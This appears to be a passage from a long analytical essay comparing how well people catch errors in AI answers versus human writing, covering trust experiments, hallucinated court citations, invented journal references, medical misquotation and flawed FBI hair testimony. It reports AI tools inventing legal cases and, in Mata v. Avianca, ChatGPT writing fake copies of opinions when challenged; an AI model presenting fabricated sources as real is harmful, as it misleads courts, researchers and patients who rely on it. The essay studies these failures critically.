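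Some of what critics blame on AI is therefore a property of written text. Someone who contrasts a chatbot's smooth paragraph with a doctor's hesitant speech is comparing writing with speech as well as AI with a human. A better comparison would match the chatbot's paragraph with the doctor's letter, which also has no pauses, and the doctor's speech with a talking machine's. Swerts and colleagues ran their experiments to help designers build animated characters that would look and sound unsure when the system's answer was uncertain.

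## Experiments on whether readers notice a wrong AI answer

A patient reading a chatbot's reply about two medicines has only the text to judge it by, as does a patient reading a doctor's letter. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the ways people decide whether to believe familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem for them. Several experiments have measured how well people judge AI answers, but some of the best known included no human-written answers. Those experiments can show that readers miss errors in AI text, but not whether they would catch more errors in human writing.

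### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' trust in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an early Google model, and trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o. For the exam questions, they measured internal confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

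The researchers then had each model explain its answer. They showed the questions and explanations to 122 people recruited through Prolific, who estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers without seeing the model's internal confidence.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
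| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing. The models had a much better signal, but little of it reached readers through the explanations.

It is hard to say whether 0.59 is poor by human standards, because nobody in the experiment judged human-written answers. In the lie-detection studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, the judges' AUC was 0.54. Bower and colleagues' readers picked the better-informed of two human writers 65% of the time after one short description. The tasks are very different, but the AI result falls between these two, so it gives no reason to think AI errors are unusually hard to notice.

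Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Steyvers and colleagues sampled them to cover a wide range of the models' internal confidence, which left GPT-3.5 right on only 55% of them and PaLM2 on 50%. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too trusting here, even if that expectation was correct in daily use. This problem doesn't affect the AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers.

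How the researchers obtained the explanations matters more. Each model had already picked its answer, and the prompt asked it to repeat the answer and justify it. A typical explanation stated the answer and continued with "This is because". Participants in choice-blindness experiments were in a similar position. Such a prompt leaves the model little room to express doubt, so readers might do somewhat better with replies where the model was free to hedge.

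The participants also knew little about the subjects. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave their own answer after reading the model's and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A physicist reading about colliding carts could check the physics, but these readers had to judge mainly by how convincing the explanation sounded.

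These are early models, but the internal signal does not seem to have improved greatly since. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUCs for separating a model's right and wrong answers mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding more than half of its correct answers. Even a model that conveyed its internal confidence perfectly would therefore leave readers with many errors they couldn't identify.

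### What hedges and length did to trust

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of the explanations by prompting the models to express low, medium or high certainty, and to write at length, briefly or without reasons. Another 179 people judged the results. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the versions without reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine.

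With all three models, readers trusted answers with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least, so people do notice when a model expresses doubt.

Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The extra text did not help them find the errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are below the 0.59 of the first experiment, probably because the researchers had assigned the hedges without regard to whether the model was right, so trusting the hedges misled them.

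This result may not be specific to AI. In Bower and colleagues' study, less knowledgeable readers gave human writers credit for extra details, including false ones. But a model can produce 115 words of reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, while a person who knows little about a subject may run out of things to say. If so, readers could learn something about a human writer's knowledge from the length of an explanation, but not about a model's. Testing this would require human explanations for the same questions, which the experiment didn't include.

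Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's hedges matched its internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. Readers then distinguished right answers from wrong ones better for all three models, and their estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy. This was a simulation using existing data, but it suggests that readers miss many AI errors because the text lacks a cue they would have used.

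### Strong wording in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied confident wording in model answers. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models about 7,500 exam questions in each of English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Model answers seldom include phrases that express a degree of confidence unless prompted, so the researchers supplied worked examples that included them. Raters sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure it is"), and a program trained on their ratings sorted the Llama models' phrases.

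Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. That is a lot for an answer that claims near certainty, but it doesn't show whether the wording was any use as a cue. For that, we need to know how often the model was wrong in general. The English results allow a rough comparison:

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when strongly worded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% |
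| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 38% |

Strong wording was a modest sign that an answer from GPT-4o was right, but almost no sign that one from the Llama models was. The Llama result is close to what Schneier and Sanders claimed about AI in general.

To measure how readers respond to such wording, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the opening words of an AI's reply. They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. This design isolates the effect of the wording, but participants had no chance to notice that an answer looked wrong.

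On average, participants relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time. Whether this is overreliance, as Rathi and colleagues call it, depends on the model and on how much trouble it is to look something up. If a mistake does harm *L* and looking up the answer takes effort *c*, measured on the same scale, relying on the reply makes sense when the chance of error is below *c*/*L*. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were wrong 11% of the time, so relying on them makes sense when *c* is more than 11% of *L*. Someone who rejected a third of those answers would mostly be rejecting correct ones. For Llama 3.1 8B in German, 77% of the strongly worded answers were wrong. Participants relied on strong wording in German 62% of the time, and they couldn't tell from the opening words which kind of model they were dealing with.

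Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain answers, with no statement of confidence, even more than on answers that express strong confidence. Readers seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one, as they might if a person had made it. Since most ordinary chatbot answers are plain, reducing phrases such as "I am 100% sure" would do little to make readers more careful.

The bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, in line with Japanese speakers, who say "I think" and "maybe" more routinely than English speakers do. A hedge that appears with most answers gives the listener little information, whether it comes from a person or a model.

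### Advice that was nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes how willing people are to admit they don't know an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could always say they didn't know, and some could also ask an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong.

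In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not they asked for it.

| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
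| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, participants almost stopped saying "I don't know", and they got fewer questions right. The advice must have led some of them to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people with no AI and 75.9 for people who could consult one. If we read those ratings as percentages, people with no AI, who got 28% of questions right, were overconfident by about 2 points, and people with AI advice by about 66.

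Participants who could lose money gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one. Under such a rule, which Kalai and colleagues propose for models, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI advice were 73.5% confident on average, so by their own estimate answering was worthwhile. But the figures in the table imply that they lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 8 cents for people without AI. They believed the false answers rather than bluffing, which would also explain why the threat of losing money brought back so few "I don't know" answers.

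Money did make people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI for advice less often (in Study 3, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), and they got more questions right when they had access to the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

Following the AI could have been sensible delegation even though it was usually wrong, contrary to what they argue. Whether it is sensible to trust an adviser depends on what one knows about the adviser at the time, and participants had no feedback on their answers and no reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films would reasonably believe it about a turtle. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash do better on these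 questions. All three failed on the hardest, about the vehicle a character drives, but were frequently right on the others.

The experiments also don't show that fluency made people accept the wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough, but they told the AI to answer briefly and never varied its style. A friend's one-word reply might have had the same effect. They note that people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way from their own view towards the adviser's. But that finding concerns people who already have a view, and many of these participants would have had no idea what colour the turtle was. Sun and colleagues likewise found that AI answers raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, but they too had no human adviser for comparison.

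A follow-up experiment could give the same wrong answers to a third group and say that they came from another participant or a film critic. If this group stopped answering "I don't know" to the same extent, the effect would come from advice in general. AI would then differ from other advisers in how often people can consult it, which is a difference of scale.

### Friendly chatbots and the name on the answer

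Price and Stone's students preferred the more confident of two human advisers, and a chatbot's manner can evidently gain people's trust too. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State University that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar attribute this to friendly conversation weakening many people's assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

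If they are right, readers are warier of AI text when they know a machine wrote it, but less wary when it reads as if a person wrote it. An experimenter can separate these two effects by showing everyone the same text and telling half of them that a doctor wrote it and half that a chatbot did. Any difference in trust must then come from the stated author.

An authorship label alone can change how much readers trust a text without helping them find its errors. Suppose readers rate correct answers as 80% likely to be right and wrong answers as 75% likely, and a "written by AI" label lowers both ratings by 20 points. Their average rating may now be closer to the actual share of correct answers, but they are no better at telling which answers are wrong. The label would help with that only if it led them to read more closely or check other sources.

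According to McVerry, the verification tools in Liao and Sundar's study can make users more sceptical. But a tool that made people doubt everything equally would protect them from some errors and also lead them to reject a lot of correct advice.

### Judging a source by one good answer

Readers can also judge a source by its record. Someone who gets a hard chemistry question right will probably get an easier one right too, and people often make this kind of inference. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested whether such inferences work for language models. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected almost 19,000 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

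For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not make them expect good arithmetic. Wrong answers, especially to easy questions, affected their estimates more than right answers did. One participant explained a revision by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they failed in many cases with Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model. The model calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football team, then failed on an almost identical question about them. In each case, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

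A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Users soon notice the weaker model's limits and give it only arithmetic, which it gets right. They trust the stronger model with all three subjects, and if they ask about each equally often, a third of its answers are wrong.

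It is less clear that this happens with real models. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate the participants' judgements and used it to score eight models. GPT-4 came first when mistakes and successes counted equally, but last when mistakes counted 99 times as much. With the second weighting, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have that a model could answer the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best of the eight, a small early model called Alpaca, scored 0.392. So people would have given each model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed. First and last place differ by about one percentage point, which is weak support for the idea that better models mislead people more.

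An appendix to the paper compares models with people directly, which makes its result more useful. Vafa and colleagues repeated the survey with school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles, and told participants that the answers came from either AI systems or people, without saying which. Participants predicted people's performance better than models'. People were more likely than models to be right when participants expected a right answer, and to be wrong when participants expected a wrong one. People's accuracy also rose with participants' confidence, while the relationship was less clear for models.

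Since participants didn't know the source, distrust of machines can't explain the difference. The same kind of cue was a better guide to human answers than to AI answers. This supports Schneier and Sanders's view that habits learned from human error can mislead us about AI, although they emphasised missing cues and this one was present. But the comparison was small, with 585 pairs of questions and 15 people supplying the human answers, and it used models from 2024 or earlier.

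Those 15 people were ordinary volunteers, who probably differed a lot in how much chemistry they knew, so a listener could learn a lot about one of them from a single answer. For example, if half of them get 90% of the questions right and half get 40%, someone who gets one question right has a 75% chance of getting the next one right, while someone who gets one wrong has a 47% chance. If they are instead specialists, half of whom get 95% right and half 85%, those chances are 90% and 88%, and the listener learns almost nothing from one answer.

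Patients can trust a doctor after one good answer because most doctors know the basics of their field, which their exams are meant to ensure. A model's exam results justify the same trust only if success on one question makes success on a similar one likely, as it does for a doctor. This was not always true of Llama-2, even for two nearly identical questions about a football team.

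## Errors found in court filings, journals and forensic testimony

Lawyers sign what they file, and journals send papers to expert reviewers, so an error in a brief or published article has got past at least one professional responsible for catching it. Records of these errors show what people miss when they have a client or reputation to protect, as few of the volunteers in the experiments did.

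### Invented cases in court

In 2025 the American law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates submitted a ten-page brief for clients suing the insurer State Farm. An Ellis George attorney had used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who worked its legal research into the brief. They did not know that AI had helped write the outline and did not ask, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. The ABA Journal reports that the tools included Google Gemini and two products for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision.

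The brief went to Michael Wilner, a former magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to settle a dispute over evidence. Wilner was persuaded, or at least intrigued, by the decisions it cited, but when he looked them up he found that they did not exist. According to Legal Newsline, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities were invented. Wilner struck the brief, refused the plaintiffs the evidence they had asked for and made the firms pay $31,100. Mealey's *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys’ AI Briefing Errors* (2025) breaks this down into $26,100 for Wilner's fees and $5,000 for the other side's costs.

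Few readers could have been better qualified than Wilner, yet the wording of the brief did not make him suspicious. He discovered that the cases were false because he was interested in them. He wrote that they had almost ended up in a judicial order.

The best-known case of this kind is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists ten invented cases, seven misrepresentations of case law and one false quotation. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had kept defending the cases. The demand for proof led to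 more invention, much as it did when Senator Baker pressed John Dean for Nixon's exact words.

Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to check citations, and they often find the false ones. In an appeal before the New York State courts, the plaintiff identified six non-existent cases in the defendant's opening brief. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge ended a case over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. By contrast, a patient who asks a chatbot about two medicines has no opponent who gains by proving the answer wrong.

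### Why the court database gives no error rate

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 because there was little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin thinks this is not very many, "all things considered".

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings courts have received, so the count cannot show how often such filings contain invented material. The 2,334 bad filings would be 0.23% of one million, but about 0.005% of 50 million. The count is also incomplete. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database omits inventions that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Coverage is best for the United States, where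 court records are easier to get.

The database also cannot show whether AI does worse than lawyers working alone. It leaves out false citations that have no link to AI, and most of its cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Without AI, many of those people would have cited no cases or misread real ones.

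The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first part of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools. AI use among lawyers probably rose over the same period, which would mean that the error rate fell. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

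Some of the fall may disappear, however, as Charlotin finds more cases. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May. Subtracting the later quarters from the November total leaves 1,406 from before April, so in mid-May the database could have held few of the second quarter's eventual 435. Many cases evidently enter the database weeks or months late, so the counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise.

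Researchers can calculate a tool's error rate by asking it a fixed set of questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that look up documents before they answer. These rates describe the tools' output before a lawyer reads it, so a firm that checks every citation could use a tool with a 33% error rate without filing anything false.

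### Invented references in scientific papers

Errors in scientific references are easier to count because researchers can look up millions of references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. The share without a match was stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then climbed. Some real references also have no match, because the formatting is garbled or the source is obscure, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the rise above the earlier level as hallucinated.

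| Archive | What it holds | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and humanities | 1.91% |
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed medical and biological articles | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most were spread thinly across many papers whose other references were genuine.

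The rates in the table are far below those for models working alone. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of model-generated citations were invented. Many authors find their references without AI, and others presumably remove false citations before publication, so the published rates depend on authors' habits as well as the models' reliability.

Moderators, editors and reviewers missed most of the invented references that reached them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who are not expected to check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

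Even AI researchers, who know about hallucination, let invented references through. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, each reviewed by three to five experts. GPTZero's software flagged references it couldn't find, and its staff then checked them by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from EMNLP 2025.

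Invented references carry warning signs, though readers are unlikely to notice them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and trained a program to recognise invented ones from their text alone. On citations from a model the program had not seen, it had an AUC of 0.83, compared with about 0.59 for the readers whom Steyvers and colleagues asked to judge models' explanations. The program's main clue was that invented references tend to list fewer authors. Agreement between models was another good sign, as accepting only citations given by at least three models raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%.

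Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of invented references in papers by small teams, by authors with few earlier publications and by authors whose wording suggested heavy use of AI.

### How often people misreport real sources

Long before ChatGPT, researchers were checking whether medical articles described their sources correctly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 quotations published between 1984 and 2022. A quotation here is any claim that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. The raters read the sources and judged 16.9% of the quotations to be wrong.

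Serious quotation errors in journal articles, where the source gave no support to the claim, made up 8.0% of all quotations, and minor errors made up 7.8%. One early study found articles that said immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In one minor error, an article reported "42 patients" where its source had reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another type of error was citing a paper that had only repeated someone else's finding.

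Individual studies vary widely around these averages. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anywhere from 5% to 46% of quotations wrong. The rate also depends on how it is calculated. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, notes that earlier reviews put the error rate at 20% to 25%, partly because they divided the number of errors by the number of references. Dividing by the number of claims gives a lower rate, because an article may cite one reference for several claims. Baethge and Jergas divided by claims and still found one error in six.

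The rate of misquotation did not improve over almost four decades, although journals discussed the problem throughout. Authors, reviewers and editors all have a chance to catch a misquotation, but they can't tell a wrong footnote from a right one without opening the source.

We can roughly compare the two kinds of error in medical journals. The PubMed Central articles in Zhao and colleagues' sample averaged 51 references, and Baethge and Jergas found about 1.56 quotations per reference, which makes about 80 quotations per article. If 8.0% of quotations seriously misrepresent their source, an average article would contain about six such errors. If 0.27% of references are invented, one would appear in about every seven articles. Both errors equally mislead a reader who trusts the claim, and by this estimate serious misquotation by people was more than 40 times as common as invention by AI.

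This comparison favours AI in one respect, because the only AI errors it counts are invented titles. Models also misdescribe real papers, and nobody has measured how many of the misquotations published since 2023 came from a model. The comparison also sets work that people did unaided against a literature in which only some authors used AI.

### Hair comparison at the FBI

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope. They could properly say that two hairs looked alike, but not that both came from the same person, because hairs are not distinctive enough. According to Wisconsin Watch (2017), some examiners claimed that a hair could only have come from one person. Others attached a statistical weight to the match or cited their experience to support it, for instance by saying how rarely they had seen similar hairs from two different people.

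In 2015 the FBI concluded that its examiners had made erroneous statements about microscopic hair analysis in 257 (96%) of the 268 reviewed trials in which they had testified against the defendant. According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), 26 of the 28 examiners had made such statements in court or in laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the testimony was flawed in 33 of those cases. By 2015, states had executed nine of the defendants, and five others had died on death row. A 2018 update extended the review to 484 cases and found errors in 93%.

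Unlike the court database, this review gives a rate, because the FBI started from a set of trials and then looked for errors. The 96% figure is the rate of overstated testimony, not the share of hairs that came from someone else or of defendants who were innocent.

*FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that the errors in FBI examiners' testimony went on for more than two decades before 2000, and that the FBI took another 15 years to acknowledge how common they had been. Judges, jurors and defence lawyers heard the examiners testify throughout. A review began only after courts had cleared three men whose convictions rested partly on the testimony of three different examiners. By then, DNA tests had provided a check independent of the examiners' judgement. Of the 329 wrongful convictions that DNA evidence had overturned,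 74 involved faulty hair evidence.

Santae Tribble's case shows how long one such error could last. He was 17 when a man was robbed and shot in Washington, D.C. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Bad Hair* describes the evidence against him as thin. A police informant said that Tribble had admitted involvement, but several witnesses placed him at his mother's home in Maryland. The prosecution also had an FBI analyst's examination of hairs from the killer's stocking mask. Tribble was convicted in 1980 and was not officially declared innocent until 2012, according to *Forensic Science Evidence*.

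The examiners seem to have known how to describe their evidence more carefully. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, found that erroneous statements were 86% more common in the FBI experts' testimony than in their written reports. They think pressure to convict is the most likely reason. If so, some of the overstatement was bluffing, and the incentive theory explains it well, because an examiner who overstated a match in court pleased the prosecutor and had almost no chance of being found out. But an FBI-commissioned study blamed weak leadership and overconfidence among the laboratory's managers, and examiners who learned the overstated wording from their superiors may have believed it.

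Careful wording did not always protect defendants. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial, a state expert said only that a hair was "similar" to the victim's and "consistent" with it. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that she could give no probability. Avery was convicted and later exonerated. In the exoneration cases that Cole and colleagues studied, testimony that met the FBI's standard contributed to more false convictions than erroneous testimony did. Listeners can evidently hear what they expect even when an expert states her doubt accurately, though the sample contains only convictions and so can't show how often a hedge persuaded a jury to acquit.

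### Inventing a source and distorting one

The human errors in these records mostly concern things that existed. The medical authors cited real papers, and the FBI examiners had real hairs under the microscope. Models invented whole court decisions, including the parties, dates and quotations. These errors seem different in kind, although people also invent sources and models also misdescribe real ones.

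Models misrepresent real sources as well as invent fake ones. In *Mata*, there were nearly as many misrepresentations as inventions. The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025) describes an AI-drafted brief in which many of the cited cases did not discuss the topics the lawyer cited them for, while only "a few" did not exist. Zhao and colleagues also think real references that don't support the claims they are cited for are more common than invented references.

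People invent evidence too. Cole and colleagues mention hair analysts who testified to made-up statistics, as one did in the case of Jimmy Ray Bromgard, who was later exonerated. Inventing a statistic is similar to citing a nonexistent case. John Dean also described conversations that never took place.

People seem to invent a complete reference by accident only very rarely. When Zhao and colleagues inspected unmatched references from before ChatGPT, they mostly found formatting problems and sources missing from the databases. Some authors may have made up a source in those years, but too few to show in the figures. This pattern fits Scott Alexander's theory of shame. A false reference is easy to trace to its author and hard to excuse, so a person who wants to bluff does better to exaggerate what a real paper found. Of the errors in these records, accidentally inventing an entire source comes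 closest to being unique to AI.

An invented case is also easier to catch than a distorted one. A reader can expose an invented case by searching for its name, but exposing a distorted one requires finding the decision, reading it and judging whether it supports the claim. In one lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight places in a motion where lawyers had misquoted an authority, cited one from the wrong jurisdiction or cited one that did not support their point. The opposing side had flagged a single false quotation. It may have noticed other errors, though it had good reason to report any it found.

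A lawyer can turn an invented quotation into a false description of a case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so a search for made-up quotations would have found nothing wrong.

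Errors that are easy to detect still get through if nobody checks. After journal publication, 85.3% of unmatched references remained, which suggests that few people had checked them. Checking may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up such a reference there may find an entry and conclude that the paper is real.

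Automated checks can detect invented titles much more easily than false accounts of real papers. If publishers and courts adopt these checks, the remaining AI errors will look more like the ones people have always made, and readers will find them harder to catch.

### The same error many times over

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each asked one factual question a week, a hypothetical error rate of 1% would mean 12 million wrong answers. A specialist who saw 100 people a week and had an error rate of 10% would misinform ten of them.

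The total by itself is a poor argument against the model, because it mostly reflects how many people asked. If all 1.2 billion people had instead asked specialists with a 10% error rate, they would have received 120 million wrong answers. A widely used source is more dangerous than many separate ones when its errors are all alike.

If two doctors each give wrong advice on 10% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions, so a second opinion will expose most mistakes. But if they learned the same false rule from the same textbook, they may both be wrong on nearly all of that 10%, and their agreement will make the patient more confident in the error. The same can happen to someone who asks a model twice, or who checks its answer with a friend who uses it too.

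A human profession can also repeat one error widely, as examiners at the FBI laboratory did. A defendant who asked another of the 28 examiners for a second opinion would probably have found someone who also overstated such evidence. The bureau's examiners testified in 41 states. Over 25 years, its two-week courses also taught several hundred state and local examiners, using some of the same flawed wording.

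However, Cole and colleagues found that state and local examiners gave erroneous testimony in only 39% of the exoneration cases where the examiners had linked a hair to the defendant. This figure isn't directly comparable with the FBI's 93%, because FBI examiners made such statements less often in exoneration cases than in the bureau's wider review. But it suggests that many examiners did not simply repeat the wording the courses had taught them. Copies of one model lack this independence, although different companies' models may disagree.

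A single source is easier to correct because a company can change a model's answer for all its users at once, while hundreds of examiners have to unlearn a phrase one by one. Neither correction reaches people who have already acted on the error. The FBI at least had case files and could get transcripts, yet by March 2015 it had reviewed only about 500 of the nearly 3,000 cases it had identified.

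## How much review AI work and human work need

A hospital or law firm rarely has the resources to check everything it produces. The review burden of a body of work is the amount of checking needed to bring its residual errors, the ones that remain after review, below a chosen level. This burden depends on how many errors the work contains at the start and on whether the reviewer has any sign of where to look.

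### A worked example

Suppose a human team answers 1,000 questions from patients and gets 100 of them wrong. Error cues, such as hedges, appear in 60% of the wrong answers (*s* = 0.6) and 20% of the right ones (*f* = 0.2). Assume for now that a reviewer finds every error in the answers they check. The cues mark 60 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so a reviewer who checks those 240 removes 60 errors and leaves 40.

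An AI system answers another 1,000 questions with the same error rate but gives no cues, so the reviewer has to pick answers at random and check about 600 to find 60 of the 100 errors. The table adds a second AI system, which is wrong only 4% of the time and also gives no cues.

| Errors left | Checks of human work (10% wrong, cues) | Checks of AI work (10% wrong, no cues) | Checks of AI work (4% wrong, no cues) |
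|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 240 | 600 | 0 |
| 10 | 810 | 900 | 750 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The cues save 360 checks when 40 errors are tolerable, 90 when ten are, and none when the work must be perfect. Of the 760 human answers without a cue, 40 are wrong, or one in 19, so a reviewer can skip 19 of these answers for each error they tolerate. With AI work that has a 10% error rate, they can skip only ten. Cues help by showing which answers are fairly safe to skip, so they don't help a reviewer who has to check every answer because no errors are tolerable.

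With AI work that is 4% wrong, each tolerated error allows 25 answers to go unchecked, which is better than 19. The lower error rate more than makes up for the missing cues. In general, AI work without cues needs less review than human work if its error rate is below the rate among the human answers that sound fine, which is

(1 − *s*)*e* / ((1 − *s*)*e* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *e*)).

In the example, this comes to 5.3%. An AI system with an error rate between 5.3% and the human team's may need more or less review, depending on how many errors are tolerable.

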